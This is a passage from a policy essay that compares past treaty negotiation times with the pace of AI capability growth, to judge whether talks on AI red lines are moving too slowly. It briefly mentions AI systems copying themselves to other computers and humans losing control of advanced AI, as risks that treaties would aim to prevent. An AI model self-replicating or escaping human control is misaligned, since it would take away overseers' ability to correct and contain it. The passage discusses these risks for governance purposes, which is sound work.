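Calling three years without an AI treaty normal assumes that comparable treaties took longer, that AI is similar enough to their subjects for a fair comparison, and that governments have been working on the issue for only about three years. If all three assumptions are true, the lack of a treaty is weak evidence that states will never conclude one, but this doesn't imply that they eventually will.

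Few people defend the whole argument in print, though several have made parts of it. Bennett found that most arms control treaties took decades to make. *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, also says that stability can take decades to establish. The United States proposed UN control of nuclear resources in 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That plan failed, but if it counts as the start of work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the text took 22 years instead of ten. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to lead the body that inspects chemical weapons sites, argue that governments have dealt with global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases.

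These writers use history to argue that agreement is possible and that governments should start now, not that they should be patient. Tech Policy Press considers the possibility that climate diplomacy simply kept pace with a problem that developed slowly, but says the resulting agreements are still badly inadequate.

### Quick treaties and stalled ones

Three of the four treaties timed in the earlier chapters had no negotiating mandate after 37 months, the time since Bletchley. The exception was the landmine treaty. Because four is a small sample and all four succeeded, the table adds four treaties with a reputation for speed and four efforts that have stalled.

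| Process | First formal step | Mandate or equivalent | Text adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | December 1958: UN sets up a committee | June 1966: American and Soviet drafts | December 1966 | October 1967 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968: British proposal | March 1971: Soviet bloc accepts a separate treaty | December 1971 | March 1975 |
| Cluster munitions ban | November 2006: Norway announces talks | February 2007 | May 2008 | August 2010 |
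| Nuclear weapons ban | March 2013: conference in Oslo | December 2016 | July 2017 | January 2021 |
| Fissile material treaty | September 1993: American proposal | March 1995 | None | – |
| Protocol to verify the biological weapons ban | September 1991: expert group | September 1994 | None | – |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | April 1954: Indian proposal | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not yet |
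| Plastics treaty | December 2017: expert group | March 2022 | None | – |

The Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention had no separate mandate, so the table dates their negotiations from when both superpowers were working towards the same kind of text.

Some of the quick treaties took longer when counted from their first formal step. Governments finished the Outer Space Treaty six months after the superpowers submitted their drafts, but a UN committee had been discussing space for more than seven years by then. The General Assembly had also adopted a non-binding declaration in 1963 that supplied many of the treaty's principles. Governments wrote the nuclear weapons ban in under seven months, but this followed 45 months of conferences and preparatory work. The cluster munitions ban fits this pattern less well, although members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons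 had been discussing unexploded munitions since 2001.

The stalled efforts have failed in different ways. A fissile material treaty would stop states from making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for bombs. The Conference on Disarmament has had a mandate to negotiate one since 1995, but it works by consensus and has held only a few weeks of formal talks, in 1998. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to verify the biological weapons ban, and the negotiations collapsed. The test ban has a finished text but can't take effect until all 44 named states ratify it. Governments meant to finish the plastics treaty by the end of 2024, but sessions in Busan that December and in Geneva the following August both ended without a text.

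Even with these cases included, the evidence supports the claim that three years is a short time fairly well. Five of the eight successful treaties had no mandate after 37 months: those on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons, ozone, outer space and the nuclear weapons ban. The proportion would probably be higher in a neutral sample, because four of the eight were included for being quick. The Global Call for AI Red Lines also cites the High Seas Treaty, on conservation in international waters, as a recent success. A UN working group first met on the subject in February 2006, the General Assembly decided to develop a binding text in June 2015, and governments adopted it in June 2023. Adding this treaty would bring the count without a mandate after 37 months to six of nine.

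An early mandate has not reliably led to a treaty either. The fissile material talks got a mandate after 18 months, and the biological weapons protocol talks got one after 36. Both were further along at three years than AI diplomacy is now, but neither has produced a treaty.

### Whether AI belongs in this group

Gibbons doubts nuclear analogies, and some critics object to the comparison with treaties itself. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that states agreed on nuclear arms treaties after they had seen what the weapons could do. A pause in AI development would have to come before anyone builds a superintelligent system, and the danger of such a system is much harder to explain than an explosion that destroys a city. The post adds that companies weren't selling nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

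This difference affects how long the agenda stage is likely to last, but it is not absolute. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there. Companies were selling CFCs when governments agreed to cut them, and no army had used blinding lasers in war when states banned them. But few governments seem to have badly wanted orbiting bombs or blinding lasers, while many want more capable AI.

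Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that arms control has worked only between equals, and that Washington now wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. If he is right about Washington's intentions, the delay is deliberate, and comparing it with ordinary slow diplomacy is misleading. But his historical claim is too strong. Unequal powers can make a deal, though the stronger one needs a reason to want it. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union when the two agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one.

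When a treaty is negotiated may matter as much as what it covers. Wan and colleagues describe the years since 2010 as a time of dismantling arms control more than building it. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two most recent arms treaties in the table, on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. This century's treaties are therefore less encouraging for AI than those of the Cold War. Taken alone, they might suggest that governments can still ban weapons fairly quickly, but not with the largest military powers taking part.

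The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the closest precedent in subject matter. Its negotiators were drafting within three years of the first study, which suggests that AI as a subject does not itself slow agreement. But red lines are prescriptive rules, and according to GPPi (2026), the negotiators avoided such rules because these could quickly become outdated and might put off potential signatories.

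*What Makes International Agreements Work* (O'Brien and Gowan, 2012) examines agreements on the environment, finance and human rights, and finds that narrow agreements can demand more of states than broad ones, which often demand little. Agreements that are both broad and demanding are hard to negotiate. A short list of red lines would be narrow and demanding, as the Montreal Protocol was, so it may have better prospects than a strict treaty on every aspect of AI.

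### What a list of successes leaves out

A reference class containing only finished treaties would mislead, even if it were otherwise perfect. Suppose governments propose a hundred treaties. Twenty eventually succeed, and fifteen of those have no mandate after 37 months. The other eighty stall, and none of them has a mandate by then either.

A historian who studies the twenty successes will find that three-quarters of them had no mandate after three years, and may reasonably call that normal. But a diplomat in the third year of a new process needs to know how likely a process without a mandate is to succeed. Ninety-five of the hundred proposals have no mandate at that point, and only fifteen of those, or about 16 per cent, will succeed.

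Much of the research on negotiating times covers only talks that ended in an agreement. The collection by Gilligan and Simonelli includes only agreements that exist, and the average Moser and Rose calculated could not include unfinished talks such as the Doha round on world trade, which had already lasted more than ten years when they wrote. There seems to be no good dataset on what share of proposed treaties governments ever conclude.

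The same problem affects explanations of why some treaties were agreed quickly, such as the emphasis on time pressure in the research agenda *AI Red Lines*. Stalled talks have had deadlines too. Negotiators of the biological weapons protocol aimed to finish before a review conference in late 2001, the plastics negotiators had a 2024 target, and Guterres wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Deadlines may still help, but the fast agreements alone can't show that they do. The agenda lists the causes of fast or slow adoption as a question for further research.

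### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Here S means that states eventually conclude a binding agreement on red lines, F means that they never do, and N means that they have no negotiating mandate after 37 months:

P(S given N) = P(N given S) × P(S) / [P(N given S) × P(S) + P(N given F) × P(F)]

Start with even odds, so P(S) and P(F) are both 0.5. Three of the four treaties in the earlier chapters had no mandate after 37 months, so P(N given S) is 0.75. Assume for now that stalled processes never have one by then, which makes P(N given F) equal to 1. The result is:

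0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.375 / 0.875 ≈ 0.43

Three years without a mandate therefore lower the chance of success from 50 to about 43 per cent. If the calculation includes all eight successful treaties, five of which had no mandate after three years, the chance falls to 38 per cent. Adding the High Seas Treaty would raise it to 40 per cent.

The starting odds matter much more than the three years without a treaty. Someone who gave red lines a 20 per cent chance should now say 16 per cent, as in the example of the hundred proposals, and someone who began at 80 per cent should now say 75. They disagree about whether the great powers will ever accept limits, and 37 months of inconclusive diplomacy should do little to narrow that disagreement.

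The calculation also assumes that stalled processes never have a mandate by 37 months, but two of the four in the table did. Using that share in the formula, along with the eight successes, raises the chance of success to 56 per cent, which wrongly implies that having no mandate is a good sign. The fissile material treaty and the biological weapons protocol are remembered partly because they got as far as a mandate. A complete list of failures would include many more proposals that went nowhere in their first year, most of which have been forgotten. If one stalled process in ten had a mandate after 37 months, the first calculation would give 45 per cent instead of 43.

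The lack of a mandate is weak evidence that AI red lines will fail. It isn't evidence that they will succeed, because there is no good reason to think that lacking a mandate is more common among eventual successes than among failures.

### Other starting dates

How long AI diplomacy has gone without a treaty depends on when it began. Bletchley is a suitable starting point for frontier AI, but the Global Call lists autonomous weapons as an example of a possible red line, so the count could also start in November 2013. Someone sceptical of the summits might instead count from August 2025, when the General Assembly created its dialogue on AI governance.

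The table repeats the calculation for each date, again with even odds at the start and no mandates among stalled processes.

| Start | Months so far | Successes with no mandate at that age (four treaties) | Chance of success | Successes with no mandate at that age (eight treaties) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 156 | 1 of 4 | 20% | 1 of 8 | 11% |
| November 2023 | 37 | 3 of 4 | 43% | 5 of 8 | 38% |
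| August 2025 | 15 | 3 or 4 of 4 | 43–50% | 6 or 7 of 8 | 43–47% |

The last row gives ranges because the landmine talks also got their mandate after about 15 months, so a difference of a few weeks decides whether they fall before or after the cutoff. The percentages are rough because there are so few cases.

Moving the start from 2023 to 2025 makes little difference, but moving it back to 2013 cuts the chance by at least half, because only the chemical weapons talks waited that long for a mandate and still produced a treaty. Thirteen years without a mandate is therefore fairly strong evidence that the autonomous weapons talks have stalled, although the calculation ignores the experts' progress in that time, including the drafting exercise that members approved in November 2026. The 2013 figure does not apply to frontier AI, because the diplomats in Geneva were discussing weapons, and no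 government could have asked them in 2013 to limit models that did not exist.

### Better signals than elapsed time

A signal is useful if it was usually present in successful talks and absent from stalled ones. A mandate is only partly useful by this standard. It separates serious negotiations from proposals that never get started, which are probably the largest group of failures, but all four stalled efforts in the table also had one. A mandate for AI red lines would therefore be real progress, but not a strong sign that a treaty was near.

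A shared draft is a somewhat better sign of progress, particularly if governments are settling its disputed passages, as the chemical weapons negotiators did with their rolling text. The existence of a draft alone is weaker evidence, since the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol when its draft was nearly complete. Governments have no shared draft on AI red lines, though outsiders have offered them material. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, outlines a safety protocol with four levels of risk. Countries could regulate the least risky systems as they liked. Systems at the second level would need a licence under common standards, and those at the third could be developed only in a joint international laboratory. At the highest level, nobody could develop a system until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

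Agreement between the leading powers on the main dispute has been the best predictor of a finished text. After Washington and Moscow found common ground, governments needed about six months to finish the Outer Space Treaty, nine months for the Biological Weapons Convention, 21 months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and five years for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Such agreement does not guarantee ratification, however. All five recognised nuclear powers signed the test ban treaty in September 1996, but the US Senate voted against ratifying it three years later. O'Brien and Gowan similarly find that an agreement needs support from parties, officials and interest groups at home, as well as from diplomats.

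Governments often take steps at home that foreshadow what they will accept internationally. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and it renounced biological weapons before the superpowers agreed to ban them. For AI, the Global Call cites the European Union's law, which bans some uses of AI, and an American plan to build up the evaluation of AI systems, which could later support agreed thresholds. A national ban on a dangerous capability in the United States or China would be a much stronger sign.

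Smaller states have sometimes concluded treaties without the leading powers, as they did on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. In those cases, a group of governments first agreed on the goal and was willing to proceed without the objectors. The governments that signed the September call on frontier AI have not gone that far.

The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worries about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' September meeting. At the meeting, they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but not on limits. If Mahmood is right that Washington wants a longer lead before it agrees to limits, more meetings may not change much until Washington changes its position.

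A clear sign of progress could raise the estimate by more than the past three years have lowered it. Suppose the two governments agreed on one specific red line, and suppose such agreements had occurred in three-quarters of the processes that eventually succeeded but only a quarter of those that stalled. With these invented proportions, the estimate would rise from 43 per cent to about 69, an increase more than three times as large as the drop caused by 37 months without a mandate.

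Slow or stalled talks can also speed up. Leicht describes how the naval arms race continued for years after the First World War, until Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The conference that produced the Washington Naval Treaty then took less than three months. The AI crisis that he and Chatham House have in mind would change circumstances in a similar way. After nineteen years of argument in the chemical weapons talks, the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections in August 1987.

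## Whether a normal pace is fast enough for AI

AI diplomacy may be too slow even if it is moving at a normal pace. Past treaties show how quickly governments can act, but not how quickly they need to act on AI. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI was changing economies, societies and security faster than institutions could adapt. Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it.

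### How rules fall behind

The concern that technology changes faster than law is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps.

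*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, adds that the gap has two causes. Lawmakers write rules for the technology of the day and seldom revise them, and legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower. Treaties have both weaknesses and also need the consent of governments that may be rivals.

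The term "pacing problem" covers three different failures. One is that a rule arrives late. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after the first scientific warning about CFCs, and the ozone layer thinned in the meantime. The protocol was still well worth having because the ozone layer can recover once emissions stop.

Rules can also become outdated as technology changes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, because in the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with them. No nuclear-armed state offers this service today. That article does little harm, but an outdated limit on AI could restrict harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

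The most serious failure is harm that becomes irreversible before any rule exists. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and copy them. A government that bans the model a year later cannot recall the copies. Some people also fear that humans will irreversibly lose control of an advanced AI system.

Negotiating faster helps keep rules from arriving too late, and drafting them flexibly helps keep them from becoming outdated. To prevent irreversible harm, governments have to act before the damage is visible, when Collingridge thought they would know least.

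### How fast AI is improving

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. METR gives models tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon of eight hours does not mean a model can replace someone for a working day. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score.

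METR (2026) estimated a horizon of under four minutes for the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released days after the Bletchley summit. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two years later, was roughly ninety times as long, at over five hours, with a margin of error from about three to twelve hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

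The doubling time depends on the starting year. By METR's figures, it is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

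In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but that models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

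*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compared METR-style estimates with data OpenAI and Google released on their own AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

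If Naam is right, AI will take over ordinary research more slowly than METR's chart suggests. But this is less reassuring about the dangers that red lines would address. An attempt to break into a computer system either works or fails, so it is more like METR's tasks than like messy office work.

### The new figures on pretraining

Another measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which falls as a language model gets better at predicting text. Models learn to do this in pretraining, the first stage of building them. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its models' loss (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly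 seven times as fast.

AI as a whole is not necessarily improving seven times as fast now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, but nearly all the gains came from later stages of training. In the forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter suggests that the sudden drop was mostly OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years.

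Two broader capability indexes did not show the same break from trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how much models gain from producing longer outputs. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster earlier, around the time models that reason step by step before answering appeared, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

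The evidence for rapid progress is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sevenfold acceleration. Negotiators would need AI progress to slow down before they could take their time, and none of these measures shows that happening.

### Forecasts and treaty dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). By this they mean roughly that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

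Their most important evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

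Naam thinks such forecasts greatly overestimate AI's progress, so a much later date for AI to outperform top experts, such as 2050, is also worth considering.

The table shows when a treaty on red lines would be ready if governments had adopted a negotiating mandate in December 2026 and then moved at the pace of each past treaty.

| Pace | Text adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine treaty | September 2027 | February 2029 |
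| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 2029 | April 2031 |
| Montreal Protocol | April 2033 | August 2034 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | May 2035 | January 2040 |

If advanced AI takes until 2050 to arrive, even a treaty negotiated at the slowest of these paces would take effect about ten years earlier. If the AI Futures Project is right, only a negotiation as fast as the landmine talks could produce a text in 2027, and that text would not bind anyone until 2029. These treaty dates are optimistic because there is no mandate to negotiate yet.

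Governments don't have to decide which date is correct before acting. A treaty that arrives twenty years early sacrifices some flexibility and perhaps some benefits, but one that arrives two years late may be useless. Anyone who gives the AI Futures Project's forecast even a one-in-five chance of being right therefore has a reason to want faster talks. Dangerous capabilities could also appear well before AI outperforms top experts in every field, since a model could help someone make a biological weapon without being better than lawyers at law.

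### How much would AI change during the talks?

If a capability doubles every d months, then over talks that last T months it grows by a factor of:

2^(T/d)

METR's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, or about 4.3 months, which is a reasonable current value for d. The landmine negotiation took nine months. At that rate, the time horizon would have doubled 2.1 times, growing by a factor of 2^2.1, or a little over four. The table applies the formula to all four negotiation stages and includes METR's slower and faster doubling times for comparison.

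| Negotiation stage | Months | Doublings (131 days) | Growth (196 days) | Growth (131 days) | Growth (89 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine treaty | 9 | 2.1 | 2.6 times | 4.3 times | 8.4 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 31 | 7.2 | 28 times | 150 times | 1,600 times |
| Montreal Protocol | 76 | 17.7 | 3,600 times | 210,000 times | 67 million times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 101 | 23.5 | 53,000 times | 12 million times | 25 billion times |

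If models can do tasks that take a person five hours when talks open, then with the middle doubling time and the pace of the landmine treaty, they would be handling tasks of about three working days when delegates adopted the text. At the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they would be handling tasks of about five months.

For the chemical weapons talks, the formula gives a task of about 30,000 working years. Nobody could set such a task or time a person doing it, so the two longest cases mainly show that the trend can't be extended that far. For those two, the number of doublings is more informative, because it suggests how often delegates would return to the talks to find the technology noticeably different.

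Even for short talks, the figure leaves out a lot. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon is also measured at a 50 per cent success rate, which is far too low for many uses.

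A fourfold increase in the time horizon doesn't make AI four times as dangerous. A model either can or can't copy itself to another computer, and it may gain that ability during the first doubling or the tenth. Better safeguards might also offset some of the added danger. But if AI speeds up AI research, as METR believes it already has at Anthropic, the doubling time will shrink during the talks and the formula will underestimate how much the time horizon grows.

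### Nuclear weapons and CFCs changed too

A sceptic could object that diplomats have always dealt with subjects that change during the talks. While governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers put nuclear missiles in silos and on submarines, and two more countries built the bomb. During the ozone talks, the science changed almost every year.

However, AI is changing much faster than CFC use did. According to UNEP's figures, use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 outside spray cans grew by 56 per cent between 1976 and 1983, doubling about every eleven years. At that rate, it would have grown by about half over the 76 months of the ozone negotiation. A proposal from 1981 still roughly fit the scale of the problem in 1987, but few people in 2020 could have described the AI models of 2026.

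A better version of the objection is that treaties need not describe the technology at all. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans acquiring nuclear weapons, however a country makes or delivers them, so new missiles did not make it outdated. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose, so it covers poisons that nobody had invented in 1992. Garekar reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made a similar point when he compared AI rules to traffic lights, which drivers understand the same way in New York, Beijing or Moscow. The comparison also fits changes in technology, because a red light applies to every car, whatever its engine.

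Some AI red lines could work like this. For example, a rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons does not depend on how an AI system works. A limit based on a technical measurement would become outdated much faster. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A treaty that capped pretraining loss would have treated them the same. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and get feedback.

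A ban on self-replication would fall in between. The prohibited conduct would stay the same, but the tests for whether a model can do it would need frequent revision. Negotiators could write the ban into the treaty and put the tests in an annex, much as they did with the chemical lists.

Durable wording keeps rules from becoming outdated, but it does not get them written sooner. The purpose-based ban on chemical weapons was well worded, but it took 24 years to write and was finished in 1992, four years after Iraq gassed the people of Halabja.

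### Ways to shorten the lag

Governments could begin with a framework convention, as Singapore has suggested, and leave the limits for later. But this route may not be faster overall. In the ozone talks, the framework took 46 months and the protocol another 30. Garekar compares Singapore's idea to the UN climate convention, a process that has also been slow. A framework also lets leaders announce a success while postponing the hard decisions. Governments that choose this route should at least set a date for negotiating the first protocol, as delegates did in Vienna.

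Another option is to let experts propose new limits that take effect without ratification, as the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure allows for chemicals the treaty already covers. That procedure would need to be much quicker for AI. The 1990 adjustments took at least 14 months from proposal to legal effect, and METR's time horizon would grow almost tenfold in 14 months. The treaty's expert reviews take place at least every four years, and in four years the time horizon would double about 11 times.

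Updatable limits also require governments to accept rules they may have voted against, and the United States and China are unlikely to give a committee that power over their leading industry. The experts would need good information too. METR's reviewers had unusual access to Anthropic, but the company redacted details it thought could help its competitors. If an international panel had to publish its evidence, every developer might object for the same reason.

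Even choosing what to measure is difficult. Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common measure, but Mowshowitz notes that scores depend on how developers split up text and which data they use, which makes them hard to compare between companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but objects that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and companies would have a commercial interest in which measure a treaty adopted.

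A small group of states could move faster still, as the landmine negotiators did. A useful AI agreement might need only the few countries whose companies build the most capable models, but those countries would have to settle their rivalry. An agreement without them might be reached quickly but achieve little. Small groups can also cause resentment. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that a durable approach must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models or the most money.

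The smallest possible group is the companies themselves. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a certain milestone. Companies could do this within weeks. Lifland and colleagues would like them to go further and pause across the whole industry, with an international agreement to follow. But each company would have to trust the others, and a developer that believed it was falling behind could drop its promise. A treaty would make such promises harder to abandon.

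Governments could also adopt non-binding rules first. These need no ratification, which took 16 to 56 months for the four treaties, and they can become the basis for a treaty, as the 1963 declaration on outer space did. But a new government can ignore them, and leaders may feel they have done enough. Governments missed their own deadline for the risk thresholds they had promised in Seoul, and faced no penalty.

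Finally, diplomats could draft a text now and wait for an opportunity. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents. It took effect that October. They moved that fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject the year before, though few governments had wanted to make them binding. The same approach might suit the US-China channel for AI incidents, since officials could agree on reporting duties before they need them.

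This is probably the easiest of the five options, because it requires only a few experts and no concessions. If Leicht and Chatham House are right that only a crisis will produce an agreement, it may also be the most valuable. But a good draft does not protect against the crisis, and it will not help if the first serious accident is irreversible. Drafters could also prepare for the wrong event, since a text about stolen models would be of little use after a failure in automated trading.

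### The risk of haste

Collingridge's dilemma also applies to governments that hurry. They would be choosing limits when they know least about the technology, and a treaty can make a poor choice hard to undo. The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest past example. Negotiators finished it within a year of the superpowers' agreement on the basic approach, but they left out inspections. An attempt to add them later failed, and the convention still has none more than fifty years after its adoption.

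That shows governments can't count on repairing a weak treaty later. But it doesn't show that a slower negotiation would have been better. The Soviet bloc opposed foreign inspectors until the late 1980s, so the alternative in 1971 was probably no ban.

A hasty treaty might also make AI development more dangerous. Lorica notes that if governments limited pretraining, companies would have an incentive to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also find better training methods while the limit was in place, then advance quickly once it rose.

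Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For a treaty, this could mean an end date, after which the limits lapse unless governments renew them. Judging by Bearce and colleagues' results, a temporary agreement might also be quicker to conclude. The danger is that governments let it lapse, as the United States and Russia did with New START.

Haste is a greater risk for some red lines than for others. Governments have good reason to move carefully on a numerical limit on training, since a wrong number could be useless within a year. They would probably learn little by delaying a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.
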